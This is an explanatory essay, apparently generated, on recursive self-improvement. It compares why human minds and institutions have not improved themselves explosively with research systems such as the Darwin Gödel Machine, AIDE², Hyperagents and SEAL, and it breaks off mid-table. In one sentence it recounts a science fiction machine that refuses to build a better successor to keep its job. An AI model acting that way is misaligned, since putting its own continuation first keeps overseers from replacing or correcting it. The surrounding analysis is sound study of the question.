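# What stops human minds and institutions from recursive self-improvement, and whether AI shares those limits

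## What recursive self-improvement is, and why humans are a test case

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which a system's improvements make it better at further improving itself or its successors. The phrase is used mainly in writing about artificial intelligence (AI), where it refers to the prospect that AI systems will do the research that leads to better AI systems. Its origin is unclear, but Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, credit the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky with popularizing it in the 2000s, when he extended an argument from 1965.

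Humans seem like candidates for recursive self-improvement. They are intelligent, many want to be more so, and they have spent thousands of years developing schools, books and laboratories that help them think. Yet no person or organisation has improved itself at an ever-rising rate. Whatever has stopped them may or may not stop AI.

### Good's argument

The 1965 argument is the work of I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He needed only a few lines to get from there to a runaway. With the missing steps filled in, they go like this:

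1. People build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so the machine is better at it than any person.
3. People managed to design this machine. A better designer can therefore design a machine more intelligent than this one.
4. The new machine is a better designer still, and step 3 applies to it in turn.
5. The result is an "intelligence explosion", which leaves human intelligence far behind.

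I. J. Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) argued that this depends mostly on what he called the proportionality thesis, the assumption that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. A machine 10 per cent more intelligent than its maker must then be able to make one about 10 per cent more intelligent than itself. If the gain shrinks at every step, as it may where good ideas get harder to find, the total improvement might stay small. Chalmers also said the explosion follows only if there are no "defeaters", by which he meant disasters, active prevention, or unwillingness among those who could do the designing.

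Good had read a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. This did not worry him much, since such a machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment. B. V. Bowden had raised a different objection on British television in 1962, saying that there is no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man when it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good replied that if engineers could build such a machine, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the cost.

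Bowden's joke does illustrate the puzzle about humans, because reproduction makes more brains of about the same quality as before. It is not obviously what Chalmers calls an "extendible" method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent results. Chalmers remarks that better sex does not make the babies geniuses. Machine learning is probably different, because the people who wrote a learning program can usually improve the algorithm or extend the training.

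Now read steps 2 to 4 with a person in place of the machine. Teaching is an intellectual activity, and so are psychology and medicine. A cleverer person ought to be better at making people cleverer, herself included, and those people ought to be better at it again. Nothing in the repeating part of the argument mentions silicon. Chalmers even allows that the chain could start below human level, provided that the system at the bottom can make something better than itself. So humans are a test of the argument, and on the face of it they fail: they had intelligence and motive, and no chain of ever-cleverer people followed. (One could count AI as the first link in a human chain, as Chalmers in effect does. But then the link took all of history to forge, and that delay needs explaining too.)

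### Feedback, recursion, acceleration and explosion

Part of the confusion over whether humans "already do this" comes from running four things together.

In a feedback loop, a system's output later returns as its input. A pianist's practice is one example, because playing better lets her attempt harder pieces, which train her further. This is self-improvement, but it is recursive only so far as practice makes her better at practising, for instance by teaching her to hear her own mistakes. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) likewise requires a recursive improver to become better at improving itself.

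Plenty of software, like the pianist, gets better at a task without getting better at improving itself. AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, played itself millions of times and within days could defeat earlier versions that had already beaten the best human players, according to Scientific American. But learning Go did not teach it to write better learning programs.

A firm that earns 10 per cent a year and reinvests all of it grows from 100 to 110 to 121, and doubles roughly every seven years. This is a real feedback loop, but the firm gets bigger without getting better at growing. The loop becomes recursive if the firm spends some of its profit on a laboratory that finds better methods, including better methods of research. Self-sustaining acceleration also requires the growth rate itself to rise, say from 10 per cent to 12 to 15, with no new money from outside. For AI, Cunningham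 and colleagues define it as the point at which AI systems are enough to speed up progress in AI capabilities without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute (the computing power used to make a model).

Steady exponential growth does not meet that definition. The philosopher David Thorstad calculates in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that intelligence would still take twenty years to grow a thousandfold if it doubled every two years.

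The third example is an AI model that helps to train its successor. Suppose it finds a change to the training code that makes training use compute more efficiently, and the successor, being more capable, finds the next change. This process is recursive, but it may not sustain rapid improvement, because each change may help less than the one before. Yampolskiy illustrates this with a program that speeds up other programs. Run on its own code, it might gain 20 per cent in speed the first time, 3 per cent the second, and nothing after a few more rounds.

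Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, uses the first nuclear reactor to make a similar point. In the pile that Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago in December 1942, every splitting uranium atom released neutrons that could split further atoms, so there was feedback from the start. The outcome depended on *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. While *k* was below 1, the neutron level rose each time the team drew the control rod out a little, then levelled off. At *k* = 1.0006, it doubled every two minutes until the team shut the pile down. Even then, the growth was only exponential, with a constant doubling time. The pile shows that a small difference in the strength of a feedback loop can lead to very different outcomes. Yudkowsky does not claim that minds behave like uranium.

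Good used "intelligence explosion" for the whole runaway process. Cunningham and colleagues use it more strictly, to mean that AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time. For example, if the first doubling takes two years, the next one year, the next six months and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into four years. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical paper on such growth, cautions that perhaps nobody in the field expects capabilities to actually become infinite. The modellers expect their equations to fit for a while and then stop fitting.

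In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers on self-improving AI and found that nearly all of them study "bounded self-refinement", where a system improves against a fixed, external standard. In open-ended self-improvement, the system also changes the standard or the process by which it improves.

### Whose self?

"Self" could mean at least three things in the human case, and the historical record is different for each.

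A person has the brain she was born with and whatever she has learned. An institution, such as a firm or a university, can change more of itself. It can replace every member, rewrite its rules and buy new tools, and still be the same institution. In his debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson considered toolmakers whose tools help to improve one another. He thought that such mutual improvement usually runs out quickly.

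No one is in charge of improving a civilisation, but its knowledge still helps people produce more knowledge. In an essay that Choe Lab (2021) excerpts, the writer Ted Chiang argues that recursive self-improvement happens only at the level of civilisations. He says people are no more intelligent than they used to be, but they have inherited tools for thinking, such as double-entry bookkeeping and Cartesian coordinates, and they use these to invent more tools.

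Individuals and institutions have never taken off through recursive self-improvement, but civilisation as a whole may have. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* cites 1993 work by the economist Michael Kremer, who looked at roughly a million years of history and found that population and the economy grew faster as the population got larger. The acceleration came from having more people, who produced more ideas, which in turn supported more people. It was slow by any standard that matters for AI.

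The same ambiguity affects AI. Yampolskiy asks what "self" can refer to if each generation of a program replaces most of the previous generation's code. He suggests thinking of this as a system building a different, better system with the same goals. He also describes a mixed arrangement in which human scientists and their software work together to improve the software, but the scientists themselves don't change. This is a fair description of an AI company, so the right human comparison for one is often a research institution, and a limit on what one brain can do to itself may tell us little about it.

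### How an AI model is made

Current AI models are neural networks. A neural network consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a program that combines them with an input to compute an output. Engineers set the weights indirectly, by writing training code, collecting data such as text and solved problems, and running the code on large numbers of specialised chips. The code repeatedly passes data through the network, scores the result, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the score. The code, data, tests and procedures together form the training pipeline.

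AI developers use compute to train models, to run the finished models, and to test which research ideas work. Better code can replace some of this compute. Cunningham and colleagues note that progress in algorithms between 2019 and 2026 cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, by a factor of 700.

The finished weights are a file that its owner can copy exactly. Developers usually wrap the model in a harness, meaning the instructions, tools and memory that let it act over many steps. An AI system could in principle improve its harness, its weights, the pipeline that produces its successor's weights, or the chips it runs on.

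### Two rival arguments

From the fact that humans did not run away, people draw opposite conclusions about AI. One line of thought, which might go by the name of the peculiarity argument, blames features that only humans have. Yudkowsky gives its core:

1. Human discoveries have compounded. Agriculture, science and computers each made later discoveries easier.
2. Through all of this, people could not spend the gains on their own brains. They could not enlarge them, speed up their neurons or improve the low-level procedures that the neurons carry out.
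3. This inability, perhaps along with other human handicaps such as slow generations, is what kept the compounding from running away.
4. An AI system can spend its gains on larger networks, faster chips and better algorithms.
5. So AI should improve along a much steeper curve than humans did, and may run away.

Step 4 is the easiest to defend. Yampolskiy lists a dozen or so advantages of software over human programmers, including that it needs no sleep, can be copied instantly, and has source code that is far quicker to edit than DNA. Step 3 is harder to defend because it is a claim about what would have happened if people had been able to rebuild their brains, and no one has ever observed a civilisation that could. Yudkowsky's indirect evidence is that evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it did to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*,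 which suggests that brains were not becoming drastically harder to improve. He calls this version of the point "incredibly oversimplified".

The shared-limits argument blames features that any self-improver would meet:

1. People and their institutions have long put their intelligence into further improvement, and in recent decades the world economy has grown roughly exponentially and no faster.
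2. What held them to that pace was the nature of the work. The easy discoveries go first, some steps resist speeding up, and factories and power supplies take time to build.
3. None of this depends on who does the work.
4. AI systems that improve AI will face work of the same kind.
5. So their progress will slow down too.

Yudkowsky reports a short version of this argument, that there is no reason to expect anything different from a change "from carbon to silicon", and attributes it loosely to Hanson. Thorstad defends step 3 directly. He writes that the exhaustion of easy ideas is "a feature of problems, not agents", so recruiting artificial researchers will not remove it. But he grants that part of the human slowdown comes from the difficulty of holding an ever larger stock of knowledge, and that machines are very good at this. Given that exception, step 3 is true of some causes of the slowdown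 and false of others, so each cause needs to be examined separately.

The conclusion in step 5 is also weaker than it may sound. Thorstad argues against growth by many orders of magnitude, and he accepts that diminishing returns may not severely threaten research that goes only modestly beyond current knowledge. AI could surpass human ability long before its progress slowed. Fast change also doesn't require an explosion. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes a case where AI research runs ten times faster with no change in the shape of the progress curve, so that society faces a decade of progress every year.

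Both arguments depend on claims about what held humans back, and there is no reason to expect a single cause. Human minds are hard to edit, and good ideas may also be running out. A limit is evidence that AI will stop where humans stopped only if it held humans back and also applies to AI. Such a limit supports the shared-limits argument, while one that held humans back but does not apply to AI supports the peculiarity argument. Other limits may affect AI but never have mattered to humans, and human history is no guide to those.

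The test about humans is hard to apply because a limit can be real and still have slowed improvement very little. For example, people cannot rewire their neurons at will, but if a shortage of good ideas would have stopped them anyway, the fixed brain is not what stopped them. The most useful evidence comes from times and places where a limit was looser than usual, because we can check whether improvement sped up there.

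Whether AI shares a given limit will often be a matter of degree, and the answer can change as engineers alter the systems. A training run that takes months is still a wait between generations, though a much shorter one than a childhood. Escaping one limit may also help little by itself, because a mind that could redesign itself at will would still have to wait for its experiments to finish.

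## Why people cannot redesign their own brains

Yudkowsky's explanation for why humans have not had runaway self-improvement is that people could not apply their discoveries to their own brains. Taken literally this is false, because learning anything changes the brain. A child who learns to read ends up with different connections between her neurons, and she keeps many of them for life. But the basic design of her brain stays the same. Her types of neuron, the speed of their signals and the rules by which connections strengthen or weaken are much the same as in someone who never learned to read. Redesigning her brain would mean changing those features.

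A clever technique can make better use of the brain's existing machinery without improving it. Contestants at memory championships memorise long strings of digits by imagining a walk through a familiar neighbourhood and placing the items along the route. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) describes this as a hack that fits an unnatural task into machinery for finding one's way around.

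### What a redesigner would need

A neuroscientist cannot improve her own brain the way an engineer improves a program, because she has no readable record of its present state, no way to make precise changes, and no spare copy to test them on.

The record would be very large. Memories probably sit mostly in the strengths of synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. Zheng and Meister calculate that specifying all of the brain's roughly 100 trillion synapses, at 5 bits for the strength of each, would take roughly 50 terabytes, though they think a brain stores far less than this. No instrument can read all this from a living person. The closest researchers can get is a wiring diagram, which they make by cutting a dead brain into extremely thin slices, photographing them with electron microscopes and tracing each neuron from slice to slice. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium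 published one for an adult fruit fly, which has about 140,000 neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human. Even with a complete diagram, the neuroscientist would still have to work out what the connections do.

A person who wants to redesign her own brain has only imprecise tools. A drug acts on every cell that responds to it. Gene editing is also poorly suited to changing individual connections. In the retina, as Zheng and Meister note, changing one gene can alter the wiring in the same way at thousands of sites. They estimate that the whole genome holds at most about 6 billion bits of information, so even someone with complete control of it could individually set at most about one synapse in 80,000. Choosing or editing embryos avoids some of these difficulties, but it improves a future child's brain rather than her own.

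A person who wants to redesign her own brain has no spare copy of it, so she must test each change on herself, perhaps irreversibly, or on other people, whose brains differ from hers. An AI company at least has a record of its model's weights and can copy them, since they are stored in a file.

### Training, schooling, drugs and implants

People have nevertheless tried to raise their intelligence. For recursive self-improvement, the size of a gain matters less than whether it helps produce the next one.

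Working memory, the ability to hold a few items in mind while doing something with them, looks like a good first target for improvement. People with more of it do better on tests of fluid intelligence, meaning reasoning about unfamiliar problems. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* (Hagemann, Ihmels and colleagues, 2023) estimates that the two abilities share about 50 to 60 per cent of their variance. If better working memory causes higher fluid intelligence, training it should make people more intelligent.

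Susanne Jaeggi and colleagues reported in 2008 that training working memory raised intelligence. Their participants practised the dual n-back task, in which a person sees a series of positions on a screen while hearing a series of letters, and must notice when either matches the one *n* steps earlier. The program made the task harder as they improved. After 8 to 19 days of training, about 25 minutes a day, they had gained more on intelligence tests than people who did no training, and those who trained longer gained more. But people who have just spent weeks on brain training may try harder in the final test. Later researchers therefore had one group practise n-back and a comparison group practise a different demanding task, each for 20 sessions. The n-back group became much better at n-back but showed no significant advantage in intelligence, and their scores fell on six of the eight tests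 of fluid intelligence.

Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme (2016) pooled 87 publications with 145 experimental comparisons in *Working memory training does not improve performance on measures of intelligence*. According to a summary by Hagemann and colleagues, training raised scores by about 0.8 standard deviations on the practised tasks and about 0.3 on other working-memory tasks, but by less than 0.1 on tests of reasoning, reading and arithmetic. On an IQ scale, where a standard deviation is 15 points, that last gain would be under 1.5 points. Studies with larger gains in working memory did not find larger gains in these other skills, which counts against the theory that improving working memory improves them.

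Other exercises seem to do no better. Sala, Aksayli and colleagues (2019), in *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training*, combined meta-analyses of working-memory training, chess, music and video games. Once they allowed for placebo effects and publication bias, the average effect on abilities remote from the training was zero. They attribute the stronger early results to small samples. A typical experiment had about 20 people per group, enough to detect an effect of 0.8 or 0.9 standard deviations, while a more believable effect of 0.3 would require about 175 per group. Small experiments that do find an effect therefore tend to exaggerate it. Recursive self-improvement through such training fails at the first step, because becoming excellent at n-back does not make someone better at inventing a more useful exercise.

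School does more to raise intelligence. *How much does education improve intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) combined 142 estimates covering more than 600,000 people. Clever children tend to stay in school longer, so a correlation between schooling and IQ is weak evidence that schooling raises IQ. The paper therefore included only studies that used one of three designs meant to account for this.

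| Design | Comparison | IQ points per extra year | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier test as a control | People with the same early score but different amounts of later education | 1.2 | An imprecise early test cannot remove all the earlier differences |
| Change in the law | People whom a reform kept in school longer, and people it missed | 2.1 | Mostly concerns those who would have left at the minimum age |
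| School-entry date | Children born on either side of the cut-off date | 5.2 | No study checked whether the gain lasts into adulthood |

In one of the legal reforms, Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine between 1955 and 1972, at different times in different areas. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* (2015) reports that IQ tests of over 100,000 men entering military service indicated a gain of 3.7 points per year of school. Across the reform studies that Ritchie and Tucker-Drob pooled, the benefit did not significantly shrink with age.

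The smallest estimate in the table may still be too large. Two people with equal scores on an imprecise childhood test can differ in real ability, and the more able one is more likely to go to university, so part of the later gap between them existed before university. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* (2024) allows for this and finds a smaller benefit from higher education.

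Of everything people have tried, schooling is the best candidate for the start of a self-improving loop. But Ritchie and Tucker-Drob knew of no rigorous test of whether the gains add up over several years, and they suspected that the gains level off. They also could not tell whether school raises general ability or only particular skills. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* points towards particular skills, which would make the gains less useful for further self-improvement. Even if the gains are general and do add up, a pupil who has gained three IQ points may learn slightly more in her next year at school, but she will still need the full year to learn it.

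Stimulants work within hours. *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts, Jones and colleagues, 2020) analysed 47 studies of people who were not short of sleep. Modafinil improved cognitive performance by 0.12 standard deviations and methylphenidate, better known as Ritalin, by 0.21. Dextroamphetamine had no effect. Methylphenidate helped most with recall and sustained attention, improving each by a little over 0.4 standard deviations.

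These tests are simple, whereas inventing a better brain would presumably be hard. In *Not so smart?*, Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023) gave 40 people the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit. Each person took each of the three drugs and a placebo, in sessions at least a week apart. The drugs did not significantly change the chance of finding the best set, which was about one half, but people tended to work harder and end up with slightly less valuable knapsacks. On methylphenidate, they spent almost as long on the easiest problems as they did on the hardest ones with the placebo. The drugs also reduced the value people gained per move, apparently by making their choices more random, and people who were above average on this measure with the placebo tended to fall below average on the drugs.

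This was one experiment with single doses, so it does not show what regular use does. It does illustrate the problem of having no spare copy of one's brain to experiment on. Bowman and colleagues could not predict from a person's scores on standard cognitive tests how the drugs would affect that person's performance on the knapsack problem, so trying a change on other people may not show someone how it will affect her. A pill's effect also wears off without leaving her better able to design the next pill.

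Brain implants come closest to the science-fiction idea of redesigning a brain, and they have improved quickly. *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) describes a man with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the body, who used a speech implant every day for two years without researchers present and worked full time. The company Paradromics announced in September 2026 that the first person with its fully implanted device had spoken with her grandchildren on a live phone call. *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* (Silverman, 2026) reports that Neuralink said in November that American regulators had approved a pivotal trial, a late-stage trial that could support a request to sell the device. More than 30 people had taken part in Neuralink's work so far.

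All of these implants restore something that a patient has lost. Healthy people can already speak and type, and it is hard for an implant to do better. One that Zheng and Meister describe as a record-setter decoded imagined handwriting at 90 characters a minute, much slower than a good typist. Elon Musk founded Neuralink partly because he thinks fingers are too slow a link between people and computers. Zheng and Meister predict that he would communicate through an implant at about the speed of a telephone call, because the brain has little more to send. If they are right, faster electrodes will not make anyone think faster. This argument would not apply to an implant that did some of the thinking itself, but none of these devices does.

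### Physical limits

A bigger or faster brain would need more energy, even if people had the tools to build one. The brain already uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, some 20 watts, though it makes up only about 2 per cent of body weight. Each signal uses enough energy that neurons in the cortex, the folded outer layer, fire only a few times a second on average.

Larger brains are harder to wire. Signals travel along nerve fibres at about one to a little over a hundred metres per second, and in insulated fibres the speed is roughly proportional to the thickness. If a brain doubled in every dimension, it would have eight times the volume and its long fibres would be twice as long. To carry signals across in the same time, those fibres would also have to be twice as thick, which would give them four times the cross-section. Each would then fill eight times the space, so the larger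 brain would have room for no more of them than the original. The alternatives are longer delays or relatively fewer long connections. Thinner fibres would save space, but below about a tenth of a micrometre, random chemical events start to trigger false signals. A larger brain also needs a larger skull, and a baby's head has to fit through the mother's pelvis.

None of these numbers applies to computers. Moving data in chips also takes energy and time, but the signals travel at a good fraction of the speed of light, and a large data centre can draw millions of times as much power as a brain.

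A more surprising limit is how slowly people act on information. Zheng and Meister estimate the rate at about 10 bits per second, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. An expert typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives 10 bits per second. Perception gives a similar rate. A champion solver of Rubik's cubes inspected a cube for 5.5 seconds before solving it blindfolded. The cube has about 2 to the power of 65 arrangements, so he took in 65 bits at about 12 bits per second. Estimates for other activities range from 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to as much as 50 for recognising objects. By contrast, the eye's light receptors can deliver over a billion bits per second, and a single neuron in the cortex can transmit about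 10.

People think much more slowly than their senses take in information. Zheng and Meister put much of this gap down to people thinking about one thing at a time, while the senses process thousands of things in parallel. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another. Noisy neurons do not seem to explain the gap. A single fibre in the optic nerve can time an event to within a millisecond, and in one experiment a single neuron distinguished two images as accurately as the whole monkey did. Why people think about only one thing at a time remains unexplained.

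*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the rate counts only information that changes the outcome of a task, so a typist who hits the same key harder adds nothing. By that measure, a mathematician who thinks for a year and then writes a short proof has produced almost no information. The rate limits how fast people can take in and give out relevant information, but it is a poor guide to how good their ideas are.

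The slow rate at which people take in information would hamper anyone trying to understand her own brain. At 10 bits per second, reading a 50-terabyte record of her synapses would take about 1.3 million years. She could leave the reading to a computer, and colleagues could work on different parts at once, so slow intake limits an individual more than an institution.

### Why evolution has not already done it

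In *The Wisdom of Nature* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the researcher Anders Sandberg ask anyone proposing to enhance people why, if the change would be an improvement, humans have not already evolved that way. Natural selection has acted on an enormous number of small variations in the brain, so a simple change that improved it without any drawback would probably have spread already. Someone who thinks she has found such a change should suspect a hidden drawback.

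In some cases, there are good explanations for why evolution has not already improved the brain, which Bostrom and Sandberg sort into three groups. The first is that the tradeoffs have changed. A brain that used a fifth more energy would need about 80 extra kilocalories a day, which might have mattered in a famine but is less than a banana provides. The second is that evolution favours traits that leave more descendants, whether or not they make people better at mathematics. The third is that evolution could not reach some improvements, because they require materials that cells cannot make, because every small step towards them would make things worse, or because there has not been enough time.

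The limit of thinking about one thing at a time may belong in the last group. Zheng and Meister discuss the idea that brains first evolved to steer animals towards food and away from danger. An animal is in only one place and can move in only one direction at a time, so it has no use for a hundred plans at once. If human thought evolved from this steering system, it may have kept a limit that no longer serves any purpose. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has shown how neurons produce the limit.

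Stimulants fit the original worry better. They boost signalling chemicals such as dopamine, which the brain already makes and could presumably have evolved to make more of. So it is not very surprising that Bowman and colleagues found that people on stimulants put in more effort but made worse choices. But a drug that helps someone concentrate on dull material for hours could still be useful for tasks our ancestors never faced, such as exams.

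Bostrom and Sandberg's question weakens the case that people were held back only by being unable to change their brains. If most small changes have hidden drawbacks, a person with perfect editing tools might spend a long time finding a good one. Larger improvements would come from designs that evolution could not reach, and those are probably the hardest to make from a working brain. AI has a much shorter history of trial and error, so there is less reason to assume that the easy improvements have already been made.

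### Chiang's ladder

Suppose a woman with an IQ of 100 finds a way to raise it to 110. She uses the added intelligence to find another improvement, then another. If each gain is half the one before (10, then 5, then 2.5), her IQ never gets past 120. If every gain is 10 points and takes the same time, her IQ rises steadily but never accelerates.

In *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter* (2021), an essay for The New Yorker, Ted Chiang doubts that people can even begin recursive self-improvement. Many people have IQs of 130 and a few have 160, but none of them can raise another person's IQ from 70 to 100, which should be easier than making a genius smarter. He allows that it might take an IQ of 300 to raise anyone's intelligence at all. But such a person might only be able to raise others to 200, which would be a remarkable achievement but would still leave everyone on a plateau.

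An IQ score measures where someone stands relative to other people. A score of 300 would be more than 13 standard deviations above the average, where there is nobody to compare with. Going from 100 to 110 also may not take the same amount of improvement as going from 160 to 170. The ladder of IQ scores is still useful for thinking about whether gains shrink, but the scores can't measure how large each gain is.

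Chiang's observation is also too pessimistic about teaching, because there is evidence that a year of school adds between one and five IQ points. But he is right that nobody has used such gains to produce continuing improvement. School raises many people's scores a little but does not teach them how to raise their scores further.

The more serious difficulty is that the failure has two possible causes. Raising intelligence may be so hard that even an IQ of 160 makes little difference, or a person with an IQ of 160 may be no more able to read and edit a brain than anyone else. Since nobody has ever had that access, we cannot use the human record to tell the two causes apart. Chiang's plateau remains possible for AI, but the best evidence on it will come from systems that their designers can inspect and modify.

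### The argument from the smartest humans

A related argument is that perhaps extra intelligence brings little benefit beyond around the level of the greatest human minds, so a machine that reached this level would gain little by becoming more intelligent. The argument is based on people like the mathematician John von Neumann, who were far cleverer than almost everyone they met. They did not make themselves cleverer still, and despite their discoveries they did not get far ahead of the rest of humanity.

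Yudkowsky replies that all humans share one design, so even the gap between an average person and a genius is small compared with the range of possible minds. He bases this on sexual reproduction, which shuffles the parents' genes in every child, so evolution can only build complicated machinery from genes that nearly everyone has. Suppose a new mental mechanism needed ten genes, each present in half the population. Only about one person in a thousand would have all ten, and most of that person's children would not inherit the full set. The differences between people must therefore come largely from small variations in machinery they share.

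Zheng and Meister's measurements offer limited support for this. Record-holders in memory sports take in between 5 and 18 bits per second, and a professional player of the video game StarCraft manages about 10, the same as a typist. One report from 1970 implied that a woman with a photographic memory had absorbed images at 100 bits per second, but no supporting study has appeared since. The best performers seem to face the same speed limit as everyone else. Machines do not share this limit, and in StarCraft tournaments against humans they must slow down to a rate of action that a person can sustain.

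However, speed is not the same as intelligence. Yudkowsky shows that the best humans are a poor guide to the best possible minds, but not that much better minds are possible or that they would find it easy to improve themselves. Von Neumann also depended on other people's mathematics and on machines that took years to build, and a mind with a better design might too.

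## What AI systems can change about themselves

Unlike a person, an AI system can read its own code and weights, edit them precisely and test the changes on copies. How much this helps depends on which part it changes. The code around a model is easy to read, edit and test. The weights are easy to copy but hard to understand. The training pipeline is also readable code, but finding out whether a change to it helps can require training a new model.

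### The code around the model

A model's harness is ordinary text and code, so the model inside can read all of it and change any line. Chen and colleagues call this the most concrete form of an agent rewriting itself.

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a theoretical version in the 2000s, the Gödel machine, which rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite will help. Nobody can produce such proofs for a realistic AI system. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, therefore replaced proof with testing. Their system starts with a single coding agent, which is a language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) with one tool for running commands and another for editing files. It then repeats these steps:

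1. The system picks a parent from an archive of all the working agents so far. It favours agents that score well and have few offspring.
2. The parent goes through the logs of its own test results and proposes one new feature for itself.
3. The parent writes the feature into a copy of its own code. The edited copy is the child.
4. The child attempts 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest children attempt 200 in all.
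5. A child that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent. The system discards the rest.

One run took about two weeks and produced 80 new agents. On SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports from open-source projects, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks, up from 20 per cent for the original. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The new features were ones a human programmer might add, such as the ability to replace a few lines instead of a whole file, or to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best.

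The gains carried over to another model. Running on the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19 per cent of SWE-bench tasks and the improved agent solved 59.5 per cent. The gains were probably smaller than they first looked, though, because choosing the best of 80 agents by score partly selects for luck. The best agent scored 38 per cent on the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided the search, but 30.7 per cent on the full set.

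Zhang and colleagues also ran the system with one part switched off at a time. Progress tapered off quickly when the original agent made every edit. When the system kept only the latest agent instead of an archive, one bad edit made later improvements harder. The archive mattered because the best agent's ancestors included two that had scored below their own parents.

Successors have scored much higher. In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) let an agent learn from more than one failure at a time, by comparing its attempts at several tasks or studying how an agent from another branch of the family tree handled the same task. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026), this system solved 78.3 per cent of a 60-task sample of SWE-bench and 93.3 per cent of Polyglot. But it ran on Qwen3.6, a much newer model, so comparing its scores with those from 2025 does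 not show how much of the gain came from the better search.

### Whether improved agents are better improvers

Fixing bugs is a useful skill for an agent that edits its own code, but an agent could get better at it without getting better at finding improvements. Two experiments from 2026 tested more directly whether improved agents are better at finding further improvements.

In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe AIDE², a system they built to edit an agent that does AI research. Each candidate agent works on tasks such as training a model or improving another agent's harness, with a fixed budget in dollars so that it cannot win by spending more. The system then scores the candidate's solutions on data the candidate never saw. In eight days, AIDE² tried 99 rewrites and kept seven, which raised the score from 0.703 to 0.778. A research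 agent that their company's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. The best new agent also matched or beat the engineers' agent on four outside benchmarks, including one on weather forecasting, which was unlike any task that guided the search.

However, the engineers' agent wrote all 99 rewrites. The run shows that software can improve a research agent, but not that the improved agent would be better at making such improvements. Srikanth and colleagues checked this with what they call an ignition test. They took the best agent from the first half of the run and had it lead three separate runs of 50 further rounds, and did the same with the engineers' agent. The average final grades were almost identical, 0.780 and 0.782. The improved agent got near its final grade in about 20 rounds, compared with 40 for the engineers' agent, but three runs each are too few to tell whether that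 was luck.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) provides clearer evidence. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed routine written by people determines how the parent turns its test results into a proposal. *Hyperagents* lets the agent edit this routine too. The agents practised predicting which papers a conference had accepted and designing rewards for training a simulated robot. As they practised, they gave themselves a permanent memory and a way to track which changes had worked. The researchers then gave the evolved improvers 50 attempts at an unfamiliar task, building an agent to grade solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. The evolved improvers made large gains, while the original improver typically made none.

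This is real recursion, since the system got better at improving agents and the skill carried over to a new subject. But the original improver was very weak. Its paper-reviewing agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, so some of the early progress came from fixing the format. When people adapted the older system to the two practice tasks by hand, it did about as well as the self-edited one, with no statistically significant difference. Zhang and colleagues do not claim that the improvement accelerates by itself.

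Both experiments also left the language models, the tasks and the scoring unchanged. The same is true of *RSI-Opt* (2026), a system that evolves agents to improve the algorithms that train models. A better harness gets more out of a model, much as a memory champion's technique gets more out of her brain.

### The weights

A model's developer can read and change any of its billions of weights, but can't tell just by looking at a weight how increasing it would change the model's behavior. Researchers have tried to find the weights that store a particular fact and edit only those, but there is no comparable method for making a model better at research.

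Developers mostly improve a model's weights by training it further, then test the model to find out what has changed. In this respect, the model is like a child learning to read, whose brain connections change without anyone choosing how.

A model can still influence its own training by writing the material. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, describe a system called SEAL that does this. They compare it to a student who rewrites her lecture notes before an exam. It works as follows:

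1. The model reads a passage and writes a list of statements that follow from it, which the researchers call a self-edit.
2. A program trains a copy of the model on these statements.
3. The updated copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. After trying several self-edits for each passage, the program keeps the ones that led to the best answers, and trains the model to write more like them.

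The experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model with about 7 billion weights. The table shows the percentage of questions it answered correctly after learning from one passage or from 200 together.

| What the model trained on | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
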